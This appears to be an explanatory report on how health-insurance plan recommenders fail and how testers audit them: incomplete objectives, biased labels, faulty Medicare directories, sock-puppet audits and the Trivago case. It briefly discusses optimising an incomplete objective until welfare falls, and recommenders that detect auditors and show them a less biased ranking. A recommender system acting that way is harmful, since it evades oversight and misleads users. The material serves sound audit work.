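Scores also commonly leave out changes in the user's drugs. A score based on today's prescriptions treats them as fixed for the year, so a user who starts an expensive drug in March may find that the plan that looked cheapest in October doesn't cover it. Any score that uses only expected cost also leaves out risk.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied how much harm such omissions can cause. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives a machine an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world in small steps until it can't raise that objective any further.

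If this process settles, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because until then the machine can give up a little more of it and use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes.

That alone need not leave the person worse off. The main theorem adds two conditions:

- Large enough changes in any direction are either impossible or bad for the person. Mathematically, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level is compact. This holds, for example, when each attribute matters less the more of it there is, under some further technical conditions.
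- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective far enough pushes the person's welfare below any given level, and a better optimisation method does not prevent this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the process with a content site that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total welfare is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective counts only the first two. Suppose these start at 4 each and the others at 5 each, for a total of 18. The machine can at first raise revenue and engagement to 5 without reducing the others, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible. Someone who watched only these steps would conclude that the objective worked. After that, the machine can improve its score only by reducing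 diversity and well-being. It stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, so the total falls to about 14.1.

A short plan menu does not satisfy these assumptions. The recommender can only choose among existing plans, so it cannot trade away a little more of the network for a slightly lower premium. Its worst mistake would be to recommend the worst plan instead of the best, a difference of $440 in expected cost on the invented menu. A menu may also involve no trade-off. If the plan with the lowest premium has the widest network, leaving the network out of the score does no harm.

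The result matters more when insurers redesign their plans to rank well. Suppose an insurer sees that a popular site sorts by premium, and launches a Plan D with a premium of $1,100 and out-of-pocket costs of $700 in a healthy year and $7,500 in an ill one. Its expected cost is $3,160. The site now recommends Plan D, and the user's regret rises from $140 to $420 although the software hasn't changed. Rivals may respond with even lower premiums and less coverage. Legal limits can stop this process before it goes very far. In 2027, for example, a Medicare Advantage plan may charge a member at most $9,850 for in-network care, excluding drugs.

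Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that suit a plan recommender. The first is to hold constant the attributes that the objective leaves out. A site could show only plans that cover the user's current doctors and drugs, and rank those by cost. This is hard to do for everything a user might value, since nobody has a full list. The second is to include the attributes that matter most to the person now and revise the objective as circumstances change. If the machine wastes no resources, small steps towards such an objective make the person better off. A health insurance site would need to ask users about their needs every year instead of reusing last year's answers.

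### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that omissions like these reflect misspecification that is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", rather than careless design. They compare an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible circumstance, but economists have long recognised that people can rarely write one. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane prevents delivery.

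Their reasons why contracts have gaps apply to recommenders too:

- Nobody thinks of every case. A designer may not foresee that a hospital will leave a plan's network in the middle of the year.
- Filling a gap costs money. Washington's limit of five prescriptions came with a product that the exchange had not paid to customise.
- Some things are too hard to measure, such as whether a doctor will explain things well to a particular patient.
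- The parties expect to fill the gap later, once they know more.

The last reason can make an incomplete objective sensible, provided someone later revisits it. A recommender that helps most people this year may be better than one with a complete objective in three years.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. If a client with cancer asks a broker for the cheapest plan, a decent broker understands that the client also wants to keep their oncologist. A program that sorts by price will follow the instruction literally unless its makers have written in the exception. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that researchers try to build AI that can fill such gaps as people do. The makers of an ordinary scoring formula can ask experienced advisers which requests they would refuse to take literally.

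### Training on the wrong label

Software that learns from data needs a label, which is the outcome it learns to predict. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a bad label in health care. That case involved choosing patients for extra help rather than choosing a plan.

American hospitals and insurers used the software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that gave them more attention from nurses and doctors. It gave each patient a risk score, and at the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% qualified automatically. The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same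 score.

The problem came from the software's label, the patient's future medical cost. Race was not an input. The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore treated patients who had received less care as if they needed less. In a simulation that removed the difference in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

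The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the label caused much of the bias.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the measured bias by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, telling the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

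Cost is a more reasonable label for a plan recommender, because users want to know what they will pay. But someone who skipped appointments last year because they could not afford them will look healthy in the billing records. Software that relies on those records may underestimate their chance of being ill next year and recommend Plan A, whose high out-of-pocket costs give them a reason to skip care again. If they do, their low bills will seem to confirm the prediction. To break this loop, the operator would need evidence of illness that does not depend on spending, such as diagnoses or the user's own account of care they went without.

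### Wrong data in Medicare's directory of doctors

A sound objective also needs correct facts. In October 2025, CMS tried to fix a real omission in Plan Finder by adding doctors' networks. It planned to build a national directory but wanted something in place sooner. *Updates to the Contract Year 2026 Medicare Plan Finder and Medicare.gov* (Booth and Duran, 2025) announced on 25 August that SunFire Matrix, a company that runs a platform for enrolling people in health plans, would supply the data. CMS strongly encouraged, but did not require, insurers whose plans were missing from SunFire's records to send in their data by 8 September to be part of the launch.

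The directory opened on 1 October, and enrolment in 2026 plans began on 15 October. That day, The Washington Post's *Errors in new Medicare plan portal mislead seniors on coverage* (2025) reported that the directory often gave wrong or conflicting information about which doctors were in a plan's network. The newspaper had told CMS about its latest findings that morning. Some errors were still on the site at 8.30 that evening, according to RISE Health's *Washington Post report finds errors in new Medicare Advantage provider directory*.

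KFF's *Is Medicare's New Provider Search Tool a Step in the Right Direction?* (2025) describes what its staff found when they tried the tool. Many plans listed no doctors. The site sometimes showed several versions of one address for the same doctor, some in the network and some outside it. Users who compared plans side by side could see premiums and benefits but not whether their doctors took part. If a doctor was in no local Medicare Advantage plan, the site reported "No providers found" without mentioning that the doctor might accept traditional Medicare. This omission could push people towards private plans and different doctors, though nobody seems to have intended it.

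The government blamed problems with the interface and data matching. In a statement quoted in AARP's *Medicare Works to Fix Tech Glitches in New Plan Finder Tool*, it said that the commercial data was at least as accurate as what insurers typically supplied. That is a low standard, since a year earlier The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Humana, UnitedHealthcare post inaccurate network lists for Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) had found insurers listing hospitals and clinics from five health systems that had announced they were leaving the networks. An oversight letter on the Senate Budget Committee's site put more weight on the rushed launch and the reliance on one supplier.

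Errors like these make up a larger share of search results than of the directory as a whole. Suppose a doctor is in the network of 4 of the 41 plans available to a user, and the directory wrongly lists the doctor for 10% of the other 37. The directory is right about this doctor for about 91% of the plans. But a search for plans that include the doctor returns about eight, and almost half of those don't include the doctor.

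Before the directory opened, CMS made a rule for people it might mislead. *Special Election Period for Incorrect Medicare Plan Finder MA Provider Directory Information* (Mulcahy, 2025) announced on 12 September that people could change plans if they had relied on the directory, enrolled through Plan Finder itself, and discovered within three months that their preferred doctor was not in the network. They had to telephone Medicare, and could then move to another Medicare Advantage plan or return to traditional Medicare from the start of the following month. The American Medical Association's *CMS puts patients first by extending enrollments for Medicare Plan Finder* later praised this advance provision as a response to errors.

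This remedy was useful but had large gaps. Someone who saw their doctor only once a year, in June, would have learned of the error too late. The right did not cover a user who consulted the directory and then enrolled through a broker. AARP's *Providers for Medicare Advantage Plans Now Listed on Medicare Plan Finder* (2025) points out that the memo also left open whether people returning to traditional Medicare could buy a Medigap policy regardless of their health. Without that guarantee, insurers in most states can refuse them, so returning might have been too expensive for some people.

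The directory has improved for the current enrolment season, which ends on 7 December 2026. Under a rule that CMS (2025) completed last year, insurers must submit their own data, confirm its accuracy and update it within 30 days of learning of a change. Users can now search for any licensed provider or facility. But the site still cannot show whether a doctor is taking new patients or when a contract between a provider and an insurer is about to end, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, which draws on New York Times reporting. A woman in Virginia confirmed that her periodontist was in the network, then received a $1,906 bill because the network had changed without her knowledge.

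Such changes are common. Terzo (2026) reports in *Her 2027 Advantage Plan Will Keep Her Doctor In Network* that 34 health systems have announced this year that they will leave at least one Medicare Advantage contract. A doctor may stay in a network even when the hospital where they treat patients leaves it.

CMS has not renewed the special right to switch for 2027. Stricter rules do not begin until 2028, when insurers will have to check their directories every 90 days and remove departed doctors within five working days. People choosing a plan now therefore have better data than last year's users but less protection if that data is wrong.

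### Right for the average user only

In the earlier example of 700 healthier and 300 sicker people, the average chance of an ill year is 24.5%, and at that risk Plan B has the lowest expected cost. A recommender that used this average for everyone would recommend Plan B to all 1,000, even though each of them would have a lower expected cost on another plan.

Real systems make a milder version of this mistake when they match users to a few standard profiles, or give everyone the same weights for doctors and cost. Asking more questions would help, but each one takes time and may make some people give up. A deeper difficulty, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, is that any rule for combining many people's interests involves a collective judgement about which values to pursue. So an operator should be able to say which users it expects to do worse under its rule.

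### Signs and checks

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy in the score | The operator can report success before anyone has used the plan | Rank the plans again by expected cost and see how often the top plan changes |
| Missing term | The ranking stays the same when a plan loses the user's doctor or main drug | Ask experienced advisers what else they would want to know, then look for it in the score |
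| Wrong training label | Predictions are accurate, but people who have gone without care get low scores | Compare the diagnoses of people with the same score |
| Wrong data | The site contradicts itself or the doctor's office | Telephone a random sample of the listed doctors |
| Right for the average only | Almost everyone gets the same plan | Work out regret separately for healthy and ill users, and for rich and poor |

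An operator that fixes one failure should repeat the other checks, because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a score counts out-of-pocket costs at half their proper weight and puts the user's chance of a year of illness at 50% instead of 20%. It comes to $2,850 for Plan A, $2,700 for Plan B and $3,175 for Plan C, and the recommender correctly picks Plan B because its score is lowest. If the operator corrects only the chance of illness, the score falls to $2,040 for Plan A and $2,370 for Plan B, so the recommender switches to Plan A, which is worse for the user.

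## Testing a recommender from outside with made-up users

A tester who cannot see a recommender's code can still give it the details of an invented person and record which plan it suggests. Researchers call this a sock-puppet audit when the made-up users are accounts on a website, and mystery shopping when someone poses as a customer. Most audits of working platforms are done without inside access because of legal limits and uncooperative platforms, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026).

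### Preparing the profiles

A broad worry such as "the site steers people" is too vague to test. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, suggest breaking such a worry into scenarios that state who might be harmed, how, and by which part of the system. They were writing about social media, but the method also suits plan recommenders. One scenario might be that people with diabetes who accept a site's top recommendation lose at least $200 a year more than similar people without diabetes.

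Each profile needs an answer to every question the site might ask or should ask. For health insurance, these include age, address, income, doctors, prescriptions, expected use of care and the largest bill the person could pay. Most profiles should match the mix of people who use the site. The rest should be hard cases, such as someone with eight prescriptions on a site that accepts only five. The tester should report the hard cases separately because they would distort the average.

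The tester then chooses the welfare measure and decides how close to the best plan a recommendation must be to pass. A margin of $50, for example, keeps near ties from counting as failures. The chance of illness for each profile should come from data on people who would give the same answers, so that the recommender isn't penalized for lacking information the user couldn't have provided. If a site never asks about prescriptions, though, the resulting errors should count against it, because users could have provided that information.

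Finally, the tester needs a list of every plan on the market from a source independent of the site. KFF's *Will private enrollment websites show me all of the plan choices* (2024) advises people to check private sites against HealthCare.gov. In its case against iSelect, the ACCC pointed to cheaper plans on the Australian government's site and alleged that the retailers allowed to list more plans on iSelect were paying it higher commissions.

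### Running them

For each run, the tester saves the recommendation, every option shown and its position, any "sponsored" labels, and the questions asked. Screenshots let a second person check the record.

The questions a recommender asks are evidence of how well it works. *CMA Digital Comparison Tools (DCT) Mystery Shopping and Websweep Research Report* (Firth and Martin, 2017) describes how shoppers working for the UK's competition regulator tried 56 comparison sites and apps in seven industries. Most of the broadband sites asked only for a postcode, so shoppers who wanted a particular speed often couldn't get results to match.

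Each profile needs more than one run, because results can change for reasons unrelated to the user. When the British shoppers returned and entered the same details, most results pages were the same, but a few prices and positions had changed. Paid listings vary more, so *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) repeated each Amazon search every three hours to get a representative picture of them. Advisers built on language models can be unstable too. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, found that for four of six prompts, ChatGPT's top recommendation changed across six identical runs.

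The tester should run the profiles in random order on several days, and include some identical pairs. If identical profiles get different plans 5% of the time, a 5% difference between men and women is not evidence that the recommender treats them differently.

### The whole market and the plans on display

The simplest result is the regret of each recommendation against the whole market. The tester then recalculates it using only the plans that the site displayed. The difference is the loss from plans the site didn't display. The table shows four imaginary sites recommending a plan from the invented menu to the user with a 20% chance of an ill year.

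| Plans displayed | Recommended | Regret against the market | Regret against the display | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Plan C | $440 | $440 | $0 |
| A and C | Plan C | $440 | $300 | $140 |
| A and C | Plan A | $140 | $0 | $140 |
| C only | Plan C | $440 | $0 | $440 |

The first three sites in the table have different faults. The first ranks plans badly, the second does too and also hides the best plan, and the third ranks plans well but has a poor catalogue. A tester who looked only at the displayed plans would give the fourth site a perfect score.

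A plan should count as displayed if the user can reach it by scrolling or clicking. If the tester counts only the first screen, plans that were ranked low will look as if they were filtered out. The tester also can't tell from the results alone why a plan is missing, since some insurers refuse to sell through a particular site.

Several published checks cover only the first half of this comparison, the share of the market that a site shows. CSMC's *Comparison websites are targeting single mothers* (2026) cites a count by the consumer group CHOICE in which iSelect compared 11 of 37 health funds. The Commonwealth Fund study found that online brokers showed 43% of Medicare Advantage plans, and it also looked at quality. In Miami-Dade County, the three broker sites offered only three or four of the ten plans with the top rating of five stars. In one county in Ohio and one in Texas, they offered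 none of the five-star plans.

The study suggests that plans may be missing for innocent reasons as well as commercial ones. For example, small local insurers may have less contact with national brokers. A missing plan harms only the users it would have suited best, so counting plans can't replace calculating regret.

### Posing as a customer

Software often passes the user to a salesperson, and then the test has to continue by telephone. Agents and brokers handled 70% of active enrolments through HealthCare.gov by 2023, according to *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance projections*.

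In *No Good Options* (2026), Killelea, Harden-Stein and Volk tested what happens to people who search online for health insurance. In May 2026 they invented two women in West Virginia. Dani was 30 and healthy, with an income at twice the federal poverty level. Jen was 55, had type 2 diabetes and earned slightly too much for a subsidy. Both had just lost job-based coverage, so they could join an exchange plan immediately.

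The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "Obamacare plans" and entered the women's details on the first three sites from each search. Every site was a lead generator, a business that collects contact details and sells them to agents. Hundreds of calls and texts followed. A researcher spoke to 20 sales representatives, posing as each woman ten times, and 17 of them steered her to products outside the Affordable Care Act's rules. Most were fixed indemnity plans, which pay a set amount per service regardless of the bill. One plan paid $10 towards a generic drug and $40 towards a branded one, up to $800 a year.

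This was poor advice for Dani on almost any measure, because she could have got a free Bronze exchange plan or a Silver one for $184 a month. Two representatives never mentioned the exchange to her, and two wrongly said she couldn't apply until the annual enrolment period. Jen's case is harder to judge. Silver plans would have cost her about $1,500 a month with a $7,000 deductible, and nine of her ten representatives described her exchange options accurately. But the products they preferred would probably not have paid for her diabetes care.

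Twenty calls in one lightly regulated state can't establish a national rate, and some of the callers may have worked for the same agencies. The study also can't show which trait affected the advice, because Dani and Jen differ in age, income and health. Agents' commissions generally vary by product, but the researchers did not match each recommendation to its commission. In an earlier test that Brookings describes, the US Government Accountability Office made 31 undercover calls posing as someone with an existing illness, and representatives tried to sell non-compliant cover in ten of them.

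Testers learn more from a paid seller's bad advice if they know how well unpaid advisers do. Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, sent mystery shoppers to SHIPs, the counselling services that take no commission. Five experts reviewed the scripts, and the researchers piloted them at ten sites. The researchers used Medicare's comparison tool to find plans for the shoppers to ask about, and the plans' directories to find in-network doctors.

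Of 306 attempts, 184 led to a completed session, including all 45 in-person visits but only 139 of 261 telephone attempts. The telephone attempts failed mostly because nobody called back. Counsellors rarely gave wrong answers (about 7% on average), but they often gave incomplete ones or none. When asked whether a particular doctor was in a plan's network, 26% answered correctly and 65% gave no real answer, for instance by telling the shopper to contact the plan. A broker who can't answer that question may therefore be no worse than a counsellor with nothing to sell, though sending a healthy customer away from a free plan is a different kind of failure.

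### Profiles that differ in one trait

To find out who gets worse treatment, the tester runs pairs of profiles that are identical except for one trait. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, point out that the test must specify the change, the outcome and the number that summarises the outcome. For example, the tester might change the user's age, record which plan is recommended to each profile, and calculate the difference in regret.

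It is better to compare users' regret than their recommendations, because some traits should change the recommendation. If a site recommends Plan B to everyone, that advice costs a user with a 5% chance of an ill year $340 a year and a user with a 70% chance $210 a year.

In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) used this design to audit a popular Italian comparison site for car insurance. They made 7,680 queries in random order in January 2024, compared the cheapest quote for each pair of drivers, and used pairs of identical queries as a control.

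| Pair | Quotes within €5 of each other | Median difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical drivers | 98% | €0 | €7 |
| Woman, compared with man | 89% | €0 | €4 |
| Born in Naples, compared with Milan | 10% | €29 | €92 |
| Born in China, compared with Milan | 10% | €103 | €118 |
| Born in Morocco, compared with Milan | 0% | €125 | €148 |
| Lives in Naples, compared with Milan | 31% | €147 | €367 |

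The control pairs rule out random fluctuation as the cause of the differences by birthplace. EU law forbids charging higher premiums based on nationality, and birthplace is an obvious proxy for it. The higher prices for people living in Naples might reflect real risk, though the researchers cite national figures showing more accidents, and more deaths per head, in Milan.

The profile also affected which insurers offered a quote. One insurer gave quotes to about three-quarters of the drivers with an old diesel car and to none of those with a new, small petrol car. The researchers could see from outside that a quote was missing or expensive, but not whether the insurer or the comparison site was responsible.

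With a longer series of profiles, a tester can find the point where the recommendation changes. On the invented menu, if the recommender switched from Plan B to Plan C at a 42% chance of an ill year instead of 54%, a commission weight of 0.5 could explain it, but so could a dislike of risk. To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs to compare plans that differ in commission but not in risk.

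### Do the mistakes favour the payer?

Suppose a tester knows how much commission each plan pays and runs 200 made-up profiles through a site. The site recommends the best plan for 120 of them. For the other 80, the recommended plan pays more commission than the best plan in 68 cases and less in 12.

If commission played no part, and a wrong plan were equally likely to pay more or less than the best one, about 40 of the 80 would pay more. The standard deviation of that number is √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.47, so the result is

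z = (68 − 40) / 4.47 ≈ 6.3

standard deviations above what chance would produce. The probability of a result this extreme is less than one in a billion.

The 120 correct recommendations are also evidence. Suppose the site recommended the best plan to 70 of the 75 profiles for which that plan was also the highest-paying, but to only 50 of the other 125. The site would be right 93% of the time when the user's interest and the payer's coincided, and 40% of the time when they didn't.

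These figures suggest bias if a wrong plan is equally likely to pay agents more or less than the best plan, but that assumption may be false. An insurer with low costs might offer good plans at low premiums and pay agents little. Suppose that, for each profile, 85% of the alternatives to the best plan pay more than it does. A site that chose its 80 wrong plans at random would then pick a higher-paying one about 68 times, so a careless but unbiased site would produce the same result that gave a z of 6.3. On the invented menu, no plan pays less than Plan B, so a mistake could never count in the site's favour.

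The calculation also treats the 80 mistakes as independent evidence. If the site always recommends one plan in place of a particular rival, the tester has counted a single fact about those two plans 68 times.

### Shuffling the commissions

A better test asks whether the real commissions fit the site's mistakes more closely than the same commissions would if they were dealt out at random:

1. Put the plans into groups of close substitutes, with similar cover, networks and expected costs.
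2. Leave the plans and recommendations alone, but shuffle the commissions among the plans in each group.
3. Count again how many of the 80 mistakes favour a higher-paying plan.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and see how often the count reaches 68.

If only 30 of 10,000 shuffles reach 68, commission probably has something to do with the mistakes. If low-cost plans as a class pay less commission than generous ones, every shuffle preserves that difference, so it can't cause a false positive.

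This test also gives a more accurate measure of how strong the evidence is. Suppose the mistakes all involve six close substitutes, three paying a $400 commission and three paying $100, and are spread fairly evenly among them. There are only 20 ways to assign those commissions to the plans. Even if the real assignment fits the mistakes best, that would happen by chance 1 time in 20, which is weak evidence. Running 2,000 profiles instead of 200 wouldn't help, because there would still be only 20 possible assignments. Twelve such plans, six at each rate, would allow 924 assignments and a much stronger result. If each insurer pays one rate for all its plans, the tester has to shuffle the rates among insurers instead of individual plans, which leaves fewer possible assignments.

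The plans in each group have to suit users about equally well. If the plans that suit users best still pay less than others in the same group, the shuffle repeats the original error.

### Waiting for a commission to change

The tester can avoid comparing different plans by following one plan while its commission changes. Suppose an insurer raises the commission on a plan from $100 to $400 in March and keeps its premium and benefits the same. The tester runs the same 200 profiles through the site in February and in April. The site recommends the plan to 30 of them in February and 58 in April, because 31 profiles switched to it and three switched away. If switches in either direction were equally likely, the expected number towards the plan would be 17 of the 34, and 31 is about 4.8 standard deviations above that.

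Equal odds are easier to defend here, since the plan is as good in April as it was in February. But the site might have updated its software in March for another reason, or a rival plan might have left the market. The tester should check whether recommendations also shifted towards plans whose commission stayed the same, and whether a site that earns no commission shows the same shift. Several commission changes at different times would be much more convincing than one, especially if the site recommends a plan less often after its commission falls.

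Fortune reports that insurers have stopped paying agents for certain Medicare plans, which creates some opportunities to test whether commissions affect recommendations. If a broker's site stops recommending a plan when its commission goes to zero, even though the plan is still the best one for many of the made-up users, there are few innocent explanations.

### Stores that recommend their own products

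Some online stores label paid recommendations, so a tester can compare them with the unpaid ones without knowing any prices. Amazon's product pages suggest both sponsored and "organic" related items. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021) found that the sponsored suggestions favoured Amazon's own brands significantly more than the organic ones did.

*Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) reports figures from an audit of 5,352 products, 17 of them Amazon's own brands. Those 17 received an average of 520 sponsored recommendations each and 46 organic ones. If popularity explained the gap, the organic recommendations should have favoured Amazon's products too. But part of the gap could be due to the number of slots, since Amazon appears to have given sponsored results more room on the page. The audit is evidence about whose products the recommendations favour, not about whether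 shoppers lose money, since an own-brand battery may be a good buy.

The same comparison works on a plan site that marks some listings as "featured" or "sponsored". The tester calculates regret for those plans and for the plans at the top of the site's ordinary ranking.

### What made-up users can miss

Made-up users have no history, so a recommender that draws on past medical claims, previous enrolments or browsing may treat them differently from real people. A tester can't create a believable claims record from outside. Volunteers who share screenshots of their own results can fill part of this gap, but they may not be typical users.

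Results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. The replication took about nine months of one person's work. The Italian car insurance audit repeated a 2021 study and found that the bias by birthplace had persisted. Plan menus can change within days, so the tester should save the independent list of plans on the same day as the runs.

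Testers often don't know the commission on each plan. Brokers don't have to tell users how their pay varies between plans, and MedPAC does not know how many plans a typical agent sells. Of the 35 British comparison services whose websites or apps the regulator reviewed, 13 appeared to give no information about how they made money. A tester with incomplete figures can repeat the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible commission for each plan. If the pattern disappears under some plausible figures, the test has not shown that commission affects the recommendations.

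A site may also detect the test. The Italian site blocked automated queries even though the researchers kept changing internet addresses, so they entered some profiles by hand and dropped others, including those of 18-year-old drivers. A site could also show suspected testers a less biased ranking than its customers get, which is worse because it is harder to notice than blocking. To check for this, the tester can enter a random sample of the profiles by hand from ordinary home connections and compare the results.

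Many sites' terms of service forbid automated data collection or entering false details, and the legal risk varies by country, so a tester should get legal advice before starting. Browsing without an account is safer than creating one, and the test should stop before any signed declaration or enrolment. Telephone tests also take up people's time, and a call to a SHIP may occupy a volunteer while someone with a real decision to make is trying to get through.

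## Testing a recommender with access to its code and data

A tester with inside access can change an insurer's commission in a copy of the software, rerun it for the same users and see which recommendations change, without waiting for the insurer to change the real commission. They can also see which plans a filter removed, which an outsider can only guess. But access doesn't settle every argument about what a recommender favours. In the Australian court case over the hotel comparison site Trivago, two experts studied the same algorithm and data, and one put the importance of price at about 1% while the other put it at about half.

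### How Trivago chose which offer to highlight

Trivago collects prices for the same hotel from different booking sites. The case covered its Australian site from December 2016 to September 2019. For each hotel, the site showed one offer in large green type and three others beside it in smaller type. Users could see the rest by clicking a "More Deals" button. Trivago's early television advertisements promised users their "ideal hotel for the best price".

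Booking sites paid Trivago whenever a user clicked on one of their offers, even if the user never booked. Each site bid the amount it would pay per click, known as the cost per click, and these payments were Trivago's main source of income. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes how the bids affected what users saw.

The software gave each offer a composite score and highlighted the offer with the highest one. The room price and the cost per click mattered most. Another input, the "priority modifier", adjusted the cost per click, supposedly to reflect the quality of the booking site's web page. Other inputs included the hotel's position in the search results, its past prices and how often users had clicked on it. Price was the only feature of the offer itself that entered the score, so free breakfast or free cancellation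 couldn't raise it.

Two filters also removed offers. One dropped any offer whose cost per click was below Trivago's confidential minimum. The other dropped offers that would bring in too little revenue. The software estimated this revenue by multiplying the predicted chance of a click by the adjusted cost per click, so an offer with a 10% chance of a click and an adjusted cost per click of $2 had an estimated revenue of 20 cents. The cheapest room could therefore be missing from Trivago because the booking site offering it had bid too little.

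### Two measurements of the same algorithm

The ACCC, which also took iSelect to court, sued Trivago in August 2018. The ACCC's expert was the data scientist Victor Bajanov, and Trivago's was Professor Parkes of Harvard. Both worked from Trivago's records of searches in four cities on three days between December 2017 and April 2018.

Bajanov first measured what affected the composite score most, and found that it was price, followed by cost per click. He considered this the less useful result because most offers never come close to winning, so differences between their scores don't affect what users see. He compared it to a 100-metre race, where age might explain much of the variation in times across a whole group of people but wouldn't help much in predicting which of the fastest few will win.

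Bajanov therefore used a second method, a gradient boosting model. This machine-learning technique combines many small decision rules, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. He trained it to predict which offer had won each listing (the group of competing offers for one hotel), then measured how much each input contributed to the predictions.

Parkes used the algorithm itself, with Trivago's own weights. He changed the inputs and measured how much each change affected which offer won. The table gives the range of each expert's results over the three days.

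| Input | Importance in predicting the observed winners (Bajanov) | Importance when the inputs change (Parkes) |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Cost per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Parkes thought Bajanov's model was misleading. He argued that the score was so sensitive to price that booking sites had to price their offers competitively to have any chance of winning. The serious contenders ended up at nearly the same price, and the cost per click acted as a tie-breaker among them.

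He illustrated this with apartments in his own neighbourhood. They rent for about the same amount because tenants care about rent and don't visit overpriced ones. Because rents vary so little, a model fitted to data on these apartments would make natural light seem much more important than rent.

### How both results can be right

An invented listing shows how one algorithm can produce both results. Four booking sites offer the same room, and the algorithm scores each offer as five times its payment per click minus its price.

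| Offer | Price | Payment per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $1.00 | −195.0 |
| 2 | $200 | $1.50 | −192.5 |
| 3 | $202 | $2.50 | −189.5 |
| 4 | $230 | $3.00 | −215.0 |

Offer 3 wins. It is the most expensive of the three offers that had a chance, and those three rank in the same order by score as by payment. A model fitted to thousands of listings like this one would predict the winner from the payment and give little weight to small differences in price.

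Raising Offer 3's price by 5%, to $212.10, drops it to third place, while raising its payment by 5%, or 12.5 cents per click, adds less than one point to its score. On this test, price looks far more important. But a 5% change is large compared with the $2 range in price among the three contenders and tiny compared with the range in their payments. If the tester instead halves the payment, Offer 3 loses to Offer 2. Which input looks more important can therefore depend on how far the tester changes each one.

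Justice Moshinsky considered both experts' answers potentially useful and did not choose between them. The experts had agreed that each method was valid for its own question. Bajanov's results explained the outcomes on the three days in the data, and Parkes's showed how those outcomes would change if the inputs did. The judge also pointed out that even on Parkes's figures the cost per click was the second most important factor, so Trivago's own evidence showed that payments had a large effect.

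Neither percentage measures harm to users, which has to be calculated separately. In the invented listing, Offers 1 and 2 would tie for first place at $200 if all four sites paid the same amount per click, so the payments cost the user $2. They would cost the user much more in a listing where a $230 offer ranked first.

### What the experts agreed on

The experts agreed on a set of simple counts, which turned out to be more useful than their measures of importance.

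| The highlighted offer was | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| The cheapest, or equal cheapest | 33.2% |
| Dearer than another offer | 66.8% |
| Within 1% of the cheapest price | 63.1% |
| Within 5% | 79.3% |
| Within 10% | 88.7% |
| The one with the highest cost per click | 56% |

The ACCC could truthfully say that a cheaper offer existed in two-thirds of listings, and Trivago that the highlighted offer was within 1% of the cheapest in nearly two-thirds. In the same table, about 45% of the highlighted offers that weren't the cheapest were within 1% of the cheapest price, and "tie-breaker" is a fair description of the role payment played there. The other 55% were further away, and about one in six were more than 10% dearer, which is over $30 a night on a $300 room. The judge also doubted that "tie-breaker" was the right word when the price difference was substantial.

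When the winner was not the cheapest offer, it paid more per click than the cheapest one 95.9% of the time. This is less damning than it sounds, because price and payment mattered most to the score, so an offer with a worse price could hardly win without a better payment. Parkes made this point himself and accepted that payment best explained these cases. The 95.9% figure confirms that payment could outweigh price, and the price differences show by how much.

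The counts include offers that the filters had removed, because Trivago's data had no marker for which offers users could see. A tester therefore cannot tell how much of the 66.8% came from the scoring and how much from the filters. A tester who can ask for new data should ask for that marker first.

### The claim that payment signals quality

Trivago also argued that a high payment was a sign of a good offer. A booking site pays for every click but earns money only when a click leads to a booking. Users book attractive offers more often, so a site with an attractive offer can afford to bid more. If so, the cost per click would reflect free breakfasts and flexible cancellation, even though the algorithm's score did not include them directly.

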